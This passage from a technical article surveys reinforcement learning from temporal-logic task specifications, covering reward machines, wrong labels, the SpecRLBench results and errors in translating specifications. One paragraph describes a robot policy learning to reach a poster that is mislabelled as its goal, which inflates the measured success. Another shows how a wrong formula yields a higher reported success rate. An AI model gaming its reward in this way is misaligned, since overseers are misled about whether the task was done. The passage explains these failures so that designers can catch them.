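| Run to 4 positions with a two-legged robot | Only method to succeed | Fails | Fails |

Ordinary reward machines for more than five boxes did not fit in memory. On the running task with three positions, methods that use counterfactual experiences learned faster than QCoRM, which can learn from completed subtasks only after a run ends. When the team replaced QCoRM's reward with a fixed reward of 1, the method converged to worse policies. For example, the two-legged robot reached the leftmost position without slowing down for the turn. This comparison changes only the reward, so it is good evidence that QCoRM's reward rule reduces myopia.

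Levina and colleagues prove that QCoRM, like Q-learning, is guaranteed to learn an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. But each policy receives only its subtask and the state of the environment, and the agent started from the same position in every experiment. If the starting position or the best order varied, the agent might need to approach the same ball in different ways, so one shared policy might not be enough.

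### When the labels are wrong

All these methods need a labelling function that correctly identifies which subgoals and safety conditions hold. For a robot with known coordinates, this is a simple check of whether $(x,y)$ lies in X. Levina and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can observe the true value of every label, and note that this keeps the reward machine synchronized with the environment.

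Falsely detecting a subgoal can do more harm than missing it. If the labelling function misses an arrival at X, the robot may lose only a little time, because it can stay there until the label appears. If the function falsely reports X, the automaton moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and cannot return, so the robot sets off for C without having visited X or E. With a false report on one step in 1,000, the probability of this happening is about 4% over a 40-step walk and 63% if the robot wanders for 1,000 steps. For an obstacle, a missed detection can be worse because it can cause a collision, while a false alarm may only end a run early.

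Training can make such errors more frequent. Suppose a camera mistakes a poster near A for region X. The policy for going to X is rewarded when the label appears, so it learns to walk to the poster. DIRL then measures a success rate close to 100% for the edge and records states in front of the poster as arrivals in X. The planner prefers this route because it looks reliable. More simulated runs won't reveal the mistake, because they use the same labels.

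One response is to let the robot remain unsure which automaton state it is in, as the noisy-environment method described earlier does. Another is to require several matching observations before the automaton moves. If errors were independent, two false reports in a row would occur at a given step only once in a million, but a camera pointed at the same poster will probably repeat its mistake.

Raw images also make reward shaping harder. DIRL's shaped reward depends on the robot's distance from a region, but a classifier that outputs only "in X" or "not in X" gives no distance. Jothimurugan and colleagues list raw perception as future work, including how to evaluate predicates when the robot can observe only part of its surroundings.

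### What happens as environments become harder?

*SpecRLBench*, published in April 2026, tests how well five existing methods perform on new formulas and in harder environments. It has 19 environment variants, in some of which the policy receives images instead of distance readings. The benchmark computes the labels from the simulator's true state, so it tests whether a policy can steer from images but not whether a robot can recognise its subgoals in them.

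The following table shows average success on finite tasks. "Familiar" formulas are of the kind used in training, while "new" ones are longer or have a structure that did not appear in training. RAD-embeddings gives the policy a pretrained encoding of the whole automaton.

| Method | Letter grid, familiar / new | Coloured zones, familiar / new | Robot arm, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 98% / 94% | 98% / 96% | 100% / 100% |
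| RAD-embeddings | 91% / 79% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% / 70% | 84% / 71% | 98% / 95% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% / 66% | 85% / 63% | 90% / 82% |
| LTL2Action | 59% / 1% | 58% / 4% | 37% / 0% |

GenZ-LTL does best throughout *SpecRLBench*, although it was one of the most myopic methods in the conveyor-belt and disappearing-zone tests. These results are compatible because zones in *SpecRLBench* don't disappear when the robot enters another, so a convenient first subgoal rarely ruins the task. The research group that developed GenZ-LTL also created the benchmark.

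Success rates fell and safety violations rose when the benchmark replaced a simple wheeled robot with a four-legged one, or distance readings with a forward-facing camera. The same happened when the agent could see only part of the letter grid, when the coloured zones moved, and when the formula constrained the whole robot arm instead of only its gripper. These tests used familiar formulas, so the decline came from the environment. A planner can't avoid this difficulty if the agent steers unreliably on every available route.

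Tasks for several robots were harder too. The researchers used policies trained for one robot to control several at once, ignoring collisions. GenZ-LTL completed 80% of tasks in which the robots worked independently, but only 69% of those in which they had to meet. DeepLTL completed 63% and 51%, respectively. A central program followed the shortest path through the automaton, which may not be the best way to divide the work. Some tasks also need communication that these methods lack, for example when one robot must wait until another has finished part of its job.

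These environments are still fairly abstract, with coloured zones in place of real objects. The benchmark paper lists several open problems, including adapting to labels absent from training. The growing number of possible subgoals, discussed in the previous section, is a related difficulty.

### Who writes the specification?

People usually describe tasks in ordinary language, and someone has to turn the description into a formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that language models could do this, which would spare users from learning temporal logic. Grammar checks can reject malformed formulas, but not well-formed ones that describe the wrong task.

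Take the instruction "go to X or E and then C, avoiding the obstacles". A person or a language model might group the words wrongly and write

$$\big(\text{achieve } X \text{ or } (\text{achieve } E;\ \text{achieve } C)\big)\ \text{ensuring avoid } O.$$

This formula lets the robot stop as soon as it reaches X. DIRL would find that going to X succeeds on 80% of runs and that the route from E to C never succeeds, so it would return a policy that goes to X and stops. The reported success rate would be 80%, higher than the 76% for the correct formula, although the robot would hardly ever reach C.

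Another mistake is to attach "ensuring avoid O" only to the first stage. The robot may then drive through the obstacle on its way to C and still satisfy the formula. Training would even favor this route if it were shorter.

Small error rates add up over a long specification. A hypothetical translator that gets each operator right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a correct formula about 89% of the time with six operators, but only about 55% of the time with 30. Translation errors are therefore most likely on long tasks, where planning can help most.

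AUTOSPEC can't correct such errors, because it guarantees only that the refined specification implies the original one. If the original allows the robot to stop at X, AUTOSPEC may make the robot better at reaching X and stopping there. A planner also works from the specification it is given, even if that specification is wrong, so a high satisfaction probability shows only that the robot is likely to do what the specification requires.

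A designer can catch some mistakes before training by testing the formula on a few short runs whose correct result is obvious. A run that goes from A to X and stops should fail, and so should one that reaches X safely and then crosses the obstacle to C. The first run exposes the grouping error, and the second exposes the misplaced safety condition. Both checks need only the formula and a list of labels, not a simulator or a trained policy.
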